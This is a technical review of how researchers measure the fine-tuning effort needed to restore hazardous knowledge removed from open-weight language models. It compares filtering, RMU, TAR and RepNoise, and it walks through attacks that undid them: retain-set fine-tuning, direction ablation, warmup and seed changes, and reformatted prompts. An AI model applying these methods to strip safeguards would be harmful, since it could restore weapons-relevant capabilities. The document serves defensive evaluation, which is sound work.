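# Measuring the effort an attacker needs to restore filtered or unlearned capabilities in language models

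## What counts as effort when a removed capability is trained back

Anyone can download an open-weight language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. They can then run the model on their own hardware and train it further, and the developer cannot monitor that training or recall the copies. This freedom appeals to most users, but it becomes a problem when the model has learned expert knowledge that might help someone build a weapon. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a short run of further training can make it accessible again.

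Some developers have therefore tried to build models that lack the knowledge. How much this helps depends on how much training it takes to restore the knowledge, and published figures range from a few dozen steps to more than 10,000. Much of this variation comes from differences in what researchers counted and when they stopped counting.

### Filtering, unlearning and WMDP

Pretraining is the first and by far the longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Pretraining data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from that collection beforehand. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with a list of keywords related to biological threats. Its stronger filter dropped every document that contained two or more of the listed terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Its weaker filter passed the flagged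 documents from the last phase of training to a small text classifier and kept those classified as harmless. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed single tokens (words or fragments of words) and kept the rest of the document. Training models large enough to show dangerous abilities was too expensive, so it used medicine as a harmless stand-in.

A filtered model still has relevant knowledge from neighbouring subjects. For example, a model that never saw a paper on dangerous viruses may know a good deal of cell biology, and an attacker starts from that knowledge.

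Post-hoc unlearning is applied to a finished model. The developer picks a forget set to represent the knowledge to remove and a retain set to represent everything worth keeping, then trains the model further so that it does badly on the forget set and well on the retain set. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set, which is the ideal that unlearning is meant to approximate. Filtering is meant to produce roughly that ideal model directly, but the developer has to decide what to remove before pretraining begins.

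Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced both an unlearning method and a test that later studies keep returning to. The method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and RMU changes those activations. It fine-tunes some of the lower layers to reduce a loss with two parts, which has this form in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024):

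loss = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over forget-set tokens + α × average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over retain-set tokens

Here M(t) is the activation at token t in the model under training, and M₀(t) is the activation at the same place in the original model. The vector u points in a fixed random direction, c sets how far along it the activations should go, and α sets the weight of the second part. Reducing the first part turns the model's processing into noise whenever the text touches the forbidden subject. Reducing the second part keeps its processing of other text as it was. Neither part accounts for the effects of later training. Li and colleagues presented unlearning as a promising approach for closed models, whose providers don't release the weights. Other researchers studied how well it holds up against someone who has the weights.

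The test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, WMDP: 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so that blind guessing scores 25%. The questions cover knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the hazardous knowledge itself, which makes WMDP a proxy evaluation, a harmless test that stands in for a direct measurement. Its scores support conclusions better in one direction than in the other. A model with a low score, according to Li and colleagues, probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, while a model with a high score may still lack the reasoning to put the pieces together. (Some of its questions also have shortcuts, which matters a great deal for a few of the results.)

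### Effort as time to a threshold

A fine-tuning attack trains released weights further to try to restore a removed capability. Each training step updates the weights once, using one batch of examples. Unlearning researchers call the same procedure relearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a robustness test in which the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on a small part of the removed data, or on related data, and sees how much of what was removed comes back.

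To turn this into a measure of effort one needs a point at which the attack counts as finished. The cleanest definition comes from Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They start from an attack protocol A, which fixes the weights the attacker trains, the optimiser (the rule that converts errors into weight changes), the size of the steps and the way batches are drawn. For a released model θ and a loss threshold ε, the recovery time is

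τ(θ; A) = the first step t at which the expected loss on the attack data is at or below ε

and it is infinite if the loss never gets that low. The model's resistance to a whole set of allowed attacks is then the smallest of these times:

effort(θ) = minimum of τ(θ; A) over every allowed attack A

Effort is measured as the minimum across training protocols because the attacker chooses which protocol to use. If nine protocols need 5,000 steps to restore the capability and a tenth needs 50, the effort is 50 steps, not the average of the ten.

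Rathi and Radford apply a practical version of this. Their threshold, parity, is the loss on medical text of the unfiltered baseline, a model trained in the same way on data from which nothing was removed. For each model, they pick the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights) that reaches parity in the fewest steps. They therefore take the minimum over a small set of allowed attacks, which covers one corpus and several learning rates.

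To interpret a claim such as "this model took 1,200 steps to recover", the reader also needs to know how large each step was, what score or loss counted as recovery, which attacks the researchers tried, and what they tested the model on. The test data matters because the formal definition uses the loss on the attack's own training data, and a model can reduce that loss by memorising the examples. Testing on questions or articles that the attack never used gives a better indication that the capability has returned. The same run can cross a threshold on the training data well before it crosses that threshold on new material, or without ever doing so.

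Step counts also have limited resolution, because researchers test a model only at intervals. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked refusal safeguards rather than removed knowledge. They saved 21 checkpoints between step 1 and step 3,375, at roughly logarithmic spacing. Each checkpoint has about 1.5 times the step count of the one before, so the step at which their curves cross a threshold is uncertain by about that factor. This uncertainty hardly matters when comparing 50 steps with 10,000, but it is too large to support a claim that one safeguard lasts 30% longer than another.

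### Why "resisted N steps" is only a lower bound

Every study sets an attack budget, the most training it allows the attacker. If the model hasn't crossed the threshold when a budget of N runs out, the researchers know only that recovery with that attack takes longer than N. It could take N + 1 or a hundred times N, or the attack might never succeed. Rosati and colleagues mark such runs as right-censored, a term from medical statistics for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. O'Brien and colleagues' figure of 10,000 steps comes from such a run.

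The practical reason for caution, according to Zloczower and colleagues, is that the developer commits to a safeguard before release and the attacker chooses the budget afterwards. They continued the same attack for three passes through its data against six defences on four models, and in all 72 runs the defended model ended more harmful than it had been at release. One defence on one model stayed close to its starting point throughout, but they decline to call that durable because even their longest attack was finite.

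A censored run is more informative when the researchers publish the whole curve of recovered capability against amount of training. A curve that is still rising at step N suggests that more training would restore the capability. A flat curve is more encouraging for the developer, but it doesn't rule out recovery, because performance can plateau for a long time before improving again.

The second gap, which I think readers miss more often, is that "more than N steps" holds only for the attacks the researchers ran. Effort is defined as the minimum over every allowed attack, and an attack nobody tried may be much faster. A failed attack therefore gives a lower bound only for that attack. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the overall effort, so once anyone has recovered the capability in 300 steps, the effort is at most 300 steps, whatever earlier papers reported.

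This asymmetry lowers published figures over time. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but that outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

Even a run that restores the capability can lead to an overestimate of the effort needed. Many training schedules begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from zero, and Zloczower and colleagues point out that their early checkpoints fall inside a warmup whose length was set for the full run. An attacker who planned a short run from the start would use a shorter warmup and might need fewer steps than their curves show.

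### From steps to tokens, compute and money

A step has no fixed size. The conversion to tokens is

tokens = steps × batch size × sequence length

where batch size is the number of text sequences in each update and sequence length the number of tokens in each sequence. O'Brien and colleagues used batches of 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which makes 32,768 tokens a step. Their attack ran through 305 million tokens, so it comes to about 9,300 steps if every sequence was full, in line with the round 10,000 of their headline.

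Training compute follows from a standard approximation:

training FLOPs ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, and a model's parameters are its weights. Training that updates the whole model takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, about two to compute the prediction and about four to work out how to change the weights. The factor is closer to four with LoRA, a cheaper technique that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For the full-model version of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, on a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the total is about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

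That number is easier to interpret as a share of the compute used to pretrain the model. Pretraining used 550 billion tokens, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, so the attack used about 0.055% of the pretraining compute. When the attack trains the whole model, the parameter count cancels and the share is the ratio of attack tokens to pretraining tokens. The share therefore depends on how long the developer pretrained the model. If the developer had pretrained the same model on 15 trillion tokens, the identical attack would come to 0.002%, and the safeguard would look far weaker even though the attacker used the same amount of compute. The share is useful for studying how an attack scales with model size, but judging who has the resources to carry it out requires the absolute figure.

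Multiplying an attack's hardware time by a rental price gives its cost in money. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. That is about 34 processor-hours, or roughly $100 at an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour.

Different units can give very different measures of effort, as an invented example shows. Two teams attack the same 7-billion-parameter model, pretrained on a trillion tokens, and each reports an attack of 1,000 steps.

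| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sequences per batch | 4 | 100 |
| Tokens per sequence | 500 | 2,000 |
| Tokens per step | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| Total tokens | 2 million | 200 million |
| Training FLOPs | 8.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Share of pretraining compute | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

If Team A fails to restore the capability and Team B succeeds, the two results do not conflict, because Team B trained on a hundred times as many tokens. Team A could match that number by running for 100,000 steps, and would then report far more steps than Team B for the same number of tokens.

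Tokens are the better unit for most comparisons, but two runs on the same tokens can produce different results if their batch sizes differ, because smaller batches mean many more updates to the weights. Researchers also count tokens differently. *Deep Ignorance* reports 305 million tokens over two passes through the corpus, so the attacker needed only about half that much distinct text. Zloczower and colleagues count only the tokens in the responses the model learns to produce, not those in the prompts, and count them again on every pass.

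### The recovered fraction

Models start from different scores, so studies need some way to put their recoveries on one scale. A natural choice is the recovered fraction:

recovered fraction = (score after attack − score before) ÷ (unfiltered baseline − score before)

A recovery of zero means that the attack restored none of the lost capability, and a recovery of one means that the attacked model matches the baseline. If a filtered model scores 30% before the attack and 40% after it, and the baseline is 50%, the attack has recovered half of what filtering removed, or 10 of the 20 lost points. The formula also works for losses, because every difference changes sign and the ratio keeps its meaning.

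The recovered fraction becomes unreliable when the baseline is close to the starting score. Suppose the model starts at 44%, the baseline is 46%, and the attack raises the model to 45%. The recovered fraction is again one half, but it now reflects a gain of only one percentage point. On a test of 868 questions, the size of one of the WMDP subsets in *Deep Ignorance*, the sampling error of a score in this range is about 1.7 points. That error shifts the fraction by less than a tenth when the gap between baseline and starting score is 20 points, but by more than four fifths when the gap is two points, which makes the fraction almost meaningless.

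A gap is often small because the removal barely worked or because the baseline never had the capability. Rathi and Radford, for example, found their smaller unfiltered models too weak for multiple-choice medical tests to show any effect of filtering, so they measured loss on medical text instead. A fraction alone does not distinguish these cases from a real half-recovery, so the three scores should appear beside it.

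Two other distortions can occur when the gap is wide. An unlearned model may score below chance, such as 20% on four-choice questions, because its scrambled activations favour wrong answers. If the baseline is 50%, returning to chance at 25% counts as a sixth of the recovery, although the model has relearned nothing. The attack data would also usually improve the unfiltered model, so the fraction recovered can exceed one. Zloczower and colleagues recommend running the same attack on an undefended model as a reference, to separate the effort the safeguard added for the attacker from the gains any model would have made from the training data.

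### Costs that a step count leaves out

Steps, tokens and FLOPs measure only the successful training run and leave out all other work, including obtaining the training text. The attackers in *Deep Ignorance* trained on the WMDP biology forget set, a corpus of 24,453 documents that had already been assembled for the benchmark and is available to registered users. Someone without such a corpus would have to find and sort the material, which takes subject knowledge and might well cost more than a hundred dollars' worth of processor time.

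Effort can also include failed runs. Hossain and colleagues searched for good settings with 40 trials for each pairing of attack and model. If each trial in such a search ran for 1,000 steps and the best one crossed the threshold at step 100, the paper would report an effort of 100 steps, although the search had used 40,000. The right number depends on the attacker. The first person to break a model has to run the whole search, but anyone who later copies the published settings needs only one run. Reporting the minimum is the safer convention for a developer deciding whether to release weights that will stay public for years, but it understates the effort needed for the first attack.

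Expertise is harder to measure. Someone has to choose the settings, notice when a run has gone wrong and judge whether the model's answers are correct, and no study converts this work into training steps. Some attacks also alter the weights before training begins. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates after this preprocessing and note that a claim about total compute must separately state how much the preprocessing used.

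An attack may also damage the model. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3, harmfulness rose while average accuracy on general tests fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Judged by a harmfulness threshold alone, the attacker would seem to be making progress even though the model was losing much of its usefulness. Hossain and colleagues, who also studied refusal safeguards, address this by counting only attacks that lower the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10% in relative terms. When they lifted the limit, some models looked more harmful by the compliance score but had probably lost the ability to give real help.

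The definition of effort can include the same condition by taking the minimum only over attacks that leave enough general ability intact. How much is enough depends on the use. An attacker who wants answers to narrow factual questions can tolerate a model that has become poor at mathematics, but one who needs help planning a long project cannot. A 10% limit may be too strict for the first attacker and too loose for the second.

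## Post-training safeguards that fell within tens or hundreds of steps

When Li and colleagues introduced RMU in 2024, they also fine-tuned the unlearned model on the whole forget set, and the hazardous knowledge came back. The forget set consists of papers on the subject RMU should remove, so the attack may simply have taught the model the subject again, as it would teach any model. Over the following months, other groups ran attacks using training text that left out the answers to the test questions, which makes reteaching a less likely explanation for their results. Those results are a large part of why people came to expect knowledge removed after pretraining to return quickly.

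### Relearning from text without the answers

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) first trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about fictional authors. Because the authors are fictional, the model could not have learned these facts elsewhere. The researchers then removed 200 of the question-and-answer pairs (the forget set), covering ten authors, by gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that each step raises the loss on those pairs. Their attack data named only one book by each of the ten authors, and they tested the model by asking for the others.

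The attack used LoRA with a batch size of eight. A model given 30 steps of unlearning produced the missing titles 40% of the time after 30 steps of relearning. A fresh copy of Phi-1.5, trained on the same attack data but never on the removed pairs, produced none, so the titles must have survived in the unlearned model's weights. With lighter unlearning, the success rate exceeded 70%.

Longer attacks did worse, with success falling to 30% after 48 steps and 20% after 60. For one invented author, the model gave the right title, "Le Petit Sultan", after 30 steps, but after 48 it gave "Promise by the River Algiers", a garbled version of a title in the attack data. Llama-2-7B behaved the same way after unlearning the Harry Potter novels. After 400 steps in batches of four, it again named Hermione Granger as the character who campaigns for the house-elves, but after 1,600 steps it named Dolores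 Umbridge. An attacker can stop at the best point, but a researcher who ran the TOFU attack for 60 steps and tested only the final weights would have measured half its peak success rate and missed that 30 steps were enough.

Hu and colleagues tested several gradient-based methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 wrote the attack text, which gave general background on the topics of 15 WMDP questions, and a filter removed passages that contained an answer. A language model graded free-text answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. In one case, gradient ascent had lowered the average grade to 1.27, and relearning raised it to 6.2. In a second set of tests, on Zephyr models unlearned with LoRA, the original model averaged 5.92, the unlearned models between 1 and 1.67, and the relearned models between 5.08 and 5.2. These attacks made one or two passes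 through the text in batches of four. They were probably short, since 15 questions call for little text, but the number of steps can't be calculated without knowing the text's length.

After relearning, a model that had been unlearned with RMU answered multiple-choice questions again, but the researchers couldn't effectively get it to complete sentences on the forbidden subject. If they had used only one of these tests, their choice of test would have determined whether they called the attack a success or a failure. The attack worked much better when they knew which layer RMU had altered.

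Hu and colleagues used a toy experiment to study why retraining on text without the answers can bring the answers back. They had Llama-2-7B memorise lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, unlearned the lists, and then retrained the model on passages that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in each list, the model's success rate at producing it was 8% after 7 steps, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. With three occurrences, the rate reached only 23% after 17 steps, and with one it stayed at zero. Unlearning had made both names unlikely without breaking the link between them, so making the first likely again also made the second more likely. This suggests that recovery time depends partly on how closely the model originally learned to connect the attacker's text with the missing facts. The experiment was small and used an artificial corpus, and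 its step counts don't carry over to real subjects.

### Ten harmless examples against RMU

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned three protected versions of Zephyr-7B with LoRA on between 5 and 1,000 examples. One was the official RMU version, and they made the other two themselves. The second used negative preference optimisation (NPO), a general unlearning method that trains a model away from chosen answers. The third used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard safety-training method, to make the model prefer refusals on the same hazardous topics. The unprotected model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

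| WMDP biology score | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

The last row matters most because the retain set excludes the hazardous material by design, so ten examples from it could hardly have taught the model virology. Relative to the unprotected model, those examples restored 92% of what RMU had removed, two thirds of what NPO had and 80% of what DPO had. RMU, which was built specifically to remove hazardous knowledge, thus held up less well than DPO, which is ordinary refusal training. General ability, measured on the broad knowledge test MMLU, fell by less than two points.

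Training on ten examples can take one step or many, since an attacker can put them all into one batch or go over them repeatedly. For RMU, step count is also an incomplete measure of effort, because one attack needs no training steps. Łucki and colleagues compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on forget-set questions, found the direction in which they differed at each layer, and removed it while the unlearned model was running. This raised the score to 64.7%.

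*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) turned the idea of withheld answers into a general test. The attacker trains the model on some of the removed facts, and the researchers then test it on others that cannot be guessed from the first group. If the model scores well, those facts must still have been in its weights, because it could not have learned them from the attack data.

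Fine-tuning on the accessible facts restored 88% of the models' accuracy before unlearning. RMU was one of the three methods tested, according to Łucki and colleagues. If the 88% is a ratio of accuracies, it is slightly higher than the fraction of lost accuracy that was recovered, because both scores include correct guesses. For example, a model that drops from 60% to 25% on four-choice questions and returns to 53% has 88% of its original accuracy but has recovered 80% of what it lost.

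Deeb and Roger also warn about testing unlearning on facts taught by fine-tuning, which many researchers do because it gives them full control over what the model knew. Their results suggest that such facts are harder to recover after unlearning than facts from pretraining, so these tests may make unlearning look more robust than it is. TOFU is one such test, so the 40% that Hu and colleagues measured there may understate what a similar attack would do to knowledge from pretraining, which is the kind that matters for WMDP.

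By early 2025, researchers were testing many removal methods together. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues released 64 models and concluded that even defences designed to withstand tampering "can be easily undone". Łucki and colleagues, citing an early version of the work, describe eight removal methods, including RMU, as vulnerable to varying degrees. The pattern has held on newer models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that RMU versions of Llama-3.1-8B regained 27 percentage points, averaged over the biology and cybersecurity questions, after a modest amount of relearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports full recovery after fine-tuning on a small number of forget-set or related samples.

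In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, the models that regained very little under attack were the ones whose general behaviour had already collapsed during unlearning. Such a model looks durable if it is judged by WMDP scores alone.

### TAR and the practice attack

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to prepare a model to resist fine-tuning attacks by simulating those attacks. Their two-stage method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

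The first stage works like RMU, except that each token gets its own random vector. On its own it brings the biology score down to 27.3%, and fine-tuning attacks bring it back to 61.6% on average. The second stage is the new part. It consists of 750 rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. Run a simulated fine-tuning attack of 64 steps, starting from the current weights.
2. At points along that attack, measure how certain the attacked model is of its predictions on a held-out batch of forget-set text.
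3. Change the weights from before the attack so that the attacked model would be less certain.
4. In the same update, hold the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

Written as a single objective, the training minimises

λ₁ × average over simulated attacks of L(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

where θ stands for the released weights, attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, L for the penalty on certainty, and R for the loss on harmless text plus the change in its activations. The two λ values set the balance. Computing exactly how a change in θ would alter the result of 64 further updates is too expensive at this size, so Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to θ. The correction they work out at the attacked weights can then go straight to the original ones.

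The choice of L made a large difference. Earlier work on small models had raised the attacker's loss directly. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low afterwards, so an attacker only had to train past those steps. They therefore maximised entropy, which is greatest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens. With this penalty, the attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

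The protection lasted longer than the practice attacks. In one 1,000-step attack on the biology safeguard, the attacker's loss never fell below 7 and stopped improving after about 200 steps. The same attack on LLMU, an older unlearning method, took fewer than 20 steps to reach the loss at which WMDP performance returns, so an attack's total length doesn't show how long the safeguard lasted.

Averaged over 26 attacks, the TAR model's biology score rose from 28.1% to 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU after the same attacks and 70.5% for the unprotected model. Its chemistry score stayed at chance, and its cybersecurity score reached 28.6%. TAR also lowered scores on MMLU subjects outside the restricted field by an average of 10.6 points. Tamirisa and colleagues report that where the safeguard held, the attacked model had also become poor at everything else. They regard that as the attacker's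 problem, which is fair as far as misuse is concerned, but the result suggests that the attacks failed because they broke the model.

These scores come from the revised version of the paper, which claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning and tests 26 adversaries (combinations of attack settings), with 500 steps as the default. The first version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps and tested 28 adversaries. Another group tried to reproduce the results between the two versions.

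### The re-test of TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) needed only fine-tuning attacks from the original TAR paper, which they reran on the released TAR biology model, varying one detail at a time. At the request of TAR's developers, they used the model's second release for most tests. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with batches of 32 or 64 sequences and the same peak learning rate.

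| Change to the test | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Five random seeds per attack | Two attacks reported near chance, one at about 45% | Best run above 60% for all three |
| Warmup of 100 steps instead of 30, then a falling learning rate | Large spread between runs, some failures | Consistent recovery of most of the lost accuracy |
| Standard Hugging Face training code | Large spread between runs | More stable and generally more successful |
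| Retain-set biology text instead of the forget set | Most of the lost accuracy recovered | Most of it recovered again |
| Chat formatting, answers read from free text (first release, no training) | About 25% | Above 45% |

A random seed determines the chance elements of a training run, in this case the order of the attack data. The published scores all fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so they were not misreported. But an attacker whose first run fails can start another, and effort is a minimum over attacks, so the relevant result is the attacker's best of the five runs.

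TAR's protection seems to have depended on instability in the first few steps of an attack. In those steps of an ordinary attack, the TAR model produced enormous gradients (which determine how training changes each weight). The resulting updates were so large that they probably wrecked the model, and the loss spiked. A longer warmup keeps the first updates small, and with it the spike largely disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero. The instability would also explain why models that resisted the attack came out of it damaged. Someone who trains neural networks professionally would routinely try a longer warmup when training becomes unstable.

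The attack with harmless text used the retain set, which TAR's developers built from biology the model was supposed to keep. Training on it should not have supplied any of the knowledge TAR was meant to remove, so the recovery means that the knowledge was still in the model. Łucki and colleagues' attack on RMU with ten examples showed the same for that method.

The most awkward result came from changing the prompt, which required no attack. The standard WMDP procedure gives the model a bare question and compares the probabilities of the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues instead put the question in Llama 3's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers identify the model's answer in its full response. The first TAR release then scored above 45%, so its pre-attack score had partly measured a failure to answer in the expected format. The second release didn't have this weakness, but it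 had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

They also object to how the first TAR paper summarised its own attacks. Of the 28 adversaries, 20 used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same biology corpus with different settings. Only two used LoRA, and both succeeded. Averaging over all 28 almost hid these successes, which would have been clear if the paper had reported the worst result for the defence. One of the two was a 1,000-step run, so the paper contained evidence against its claim that the defence withstood 5,000 steps.

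### What the developers replied

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted most of this criticism in an appendix to the revised paper. They traced the prompt weakness to the set of harmless conversations they had used to preserve general ability. It contained a good deal of forget-set material, so they had been training the model on material they were also trying to remove. They cleaned the data and trained new models with the same method and settings.

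The seed problem arose because a Hugging Face component that feeds data to the model was replacing the researchers' chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks used only data orders that had already appeared in the simulated attacks during TAR training. After correcting the fault, the researchers repeated a 1,000-step attack with five data orders. The loss stayed flat for about 500 steps in every run and varied widely after that. They report the 500-step results as their main finding and stress that a model trained against 64-step attacks still withstands much longer ones.

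The two groups' findings are compatible, since TAR can resist this family of attacks for 500 steps and still fail by 1,000. Resisting for 500 steps is a large improvement on fewer than 20. But the figure is limited evidence of resistance to other attacks, because the attacks tested mostly resemble the ones TAR trained against. The revised paper also reports uneven resistance to LoRA and to some unfamiliar learning rates, and an attacker who uses a slow learning-rate warmup may not meet a plateau at all. The re-test found that the knowledge returned within 1,000 steps, but not how much sooner.

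In one of Tamirisa and colleagues' own experiments, an early version of TAR failed against an attacker who first trained on harmless biology and then on the forget set, and the score reached 58.7%. They added a 64-step version of this attack to the practice set, and the score after the 500-step version dropped to 29.7%. As they argue, this proves that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time, but it also means the protection depended heavily on which attacks the developers had thought of before release.

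Qi and colleagues call for narrower claims about such defences, without concluding that the defences are worthless. Their model is the rating system for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for TAR would specify the number of steps and the fine-tuning methods, schedules and data it covers. Later studies that swept the learning rate or trained for longer have strengthened the case for such precision.

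### RepNoise and the one good seed

The same re-test covered RepNoise, the method of *Representation Noising* (2024). RepNoise targets harmful answers in general rather than knowledge of one subject, but its developers described it as removing information about harmful content, so it belongs with the unlearning methods. It trains a model on a sum of three terms:

loss = L(harmless data) − α × L(harmful data) + β × N(harmful data)

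L is the usual prediction loss, so the minus sign makes the model worse at producing harmful answers. N measures how far the activations on harmful data are from random noise, and α and β are weights. The protected Llama-2-7B-Chat reportedly still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples (2,500 steps at one pass in batches of four). The developers acknowledged that high learning rates could break the defence.

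The original code never shuffled the attack data and always chose the model's most probable next word, so repeated runs gave identical results. Qi and colleagues turned on shuffling and ran each attack five times. At the two highest of the three learning rates originally tested, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected model after the same attack. The attacks broke the defence more consistently when Qi and colleagues used their own training code, which was based on the Hugging Face trainer.

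Qi and colleagues also found errors in the original code. It computed the loss over the prompts and the blank padding that makes sequences equal in length, which probably weakened the attack. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in both the data used to train the defence and the attack data. This overlap could bias the result either way, because training on the test questions could help both the defence and the attack. Qi and colleagues kept the original data for the main comparison, so the overlap doesn't explain why their verdict differed.

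The harmless-data test went badly too. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 innocuous examples, either ordinary instructions or dialogues in which the assistant takes on an obedient persona, and it largely recovered its ability to answer harmful questions. The training made 25 passes in batches of 64, or about 50 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues, testing RepNoise as a rival to TAR, had also found little benefit: after five fine-tuning attacks, 74.5% of attempts to elicit harmful output succeeded against it, compared with 72.5% for a Llama 3 model with ordinary refusal training. (The two models differ, so the small gap between them means little.)

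A later comparison shows how misleading results from a single seed can be. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested RepNoise against another defence, BECON, and RepNoise did better in two of the attack settings. Because those results came from one seed, the researchers added two more. In both settings, RepNoise did better only on the first seed. With 20 passes through the attack data, its harmfulness scores (lower is safer) were 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91, while BECON's stayed between 24.57 and 27.47. In the other setting, which used a higher learning rate, RepNoise's scores were 9.63, 46.21 and 42.20.

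## Learning-rate sweeps and longer training

The RepNoise results depended on the order of the attack examples, which is a matter of luck. The learning rate can have a larger effect, and the attacker chooses it. If the rate is too low, the attack hardly changes the model, so a weak safeguard looks durable. If the rate is too high, the attack wrecks the model, and the safeguard again looks durable if the evaluator checks only whether the hazardous score went up.

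### Why rates that are too low or too high mislead

A model with a single weight is enough to show both effects. Let w be the distance between the weight and the value the attacker wants, and let the loss be ½Lw², where L is the curvature (how sharply the loss bends). The gradient is Lw, so a step at learning rate η gives

new w = (1 − ηL) × old w

For a given model and goal, an ηL of 0.01 removes 1% of the remaining distance at each step, so the attacker needs about 460 steps to cover 99% of the starting distance. If ηL is 0.5, seven steps are enough. If ηL is 2.5, each step overshoots the goal and leaves the weight 1.5 times as far away on the other side, so after ten steps it is 58 times as far away as it was at the start.

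A real model has billions of weights and a different curvature in each direction, but the same trade-off applies. Higher curvature forces the attacker to use a lower learning rate and therefore to train for more steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) base their theory of fine-tuning resistance on this trade-off in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*.

Most attacks in this section use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales gradients so that each weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate per step. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of steps therefore gives a rough limit on how far a weight can move, which is a quick check on claims of resistance. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight can move by about 0.0005 in 510 steps, a distance the attacker could cover in 17 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵.

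Very low learning rates can also leave weights unchanged, because weights are stored with limited precision and an update that is tiny compared with the weight can be lost to rounding. Rosati and colleagues estimate that this happens below a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶ for many language models. Testing below that rate would make almost any model look durable, whether or not it was protected.

### Ten safeguards at five learning rates

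The same paper tests ten existing safeguards at five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, with three random seeds at each. The researchers count the steps until the model scores above 60% on the WMDP biology questions or its perplexity doubles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a doubling means the attack has damaged the model. Runs that meet neither condition stop at 510 steps, which appears to be the step limit for the attack.

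Nine of the safeguards are post-training methods applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: RMU, RepNoise, TAR, a form of circuit breaking, the unlearning methods ELM, NPO, SimNPO and GradDiff, and NPO-SAM, a variant of NPO designed to preserve the unlearning when the weights change slightly. The tenth safeguard is the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. The table gives the average number of steps to the threshold at four of the five rates.

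| Safeguard | Starting score | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2% | over 510 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5% | over 510 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| GradDiff | 22.7% | over 510 | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
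| Strong pretraining filter | 40.8% | no result | no result | over 510 | 126 |

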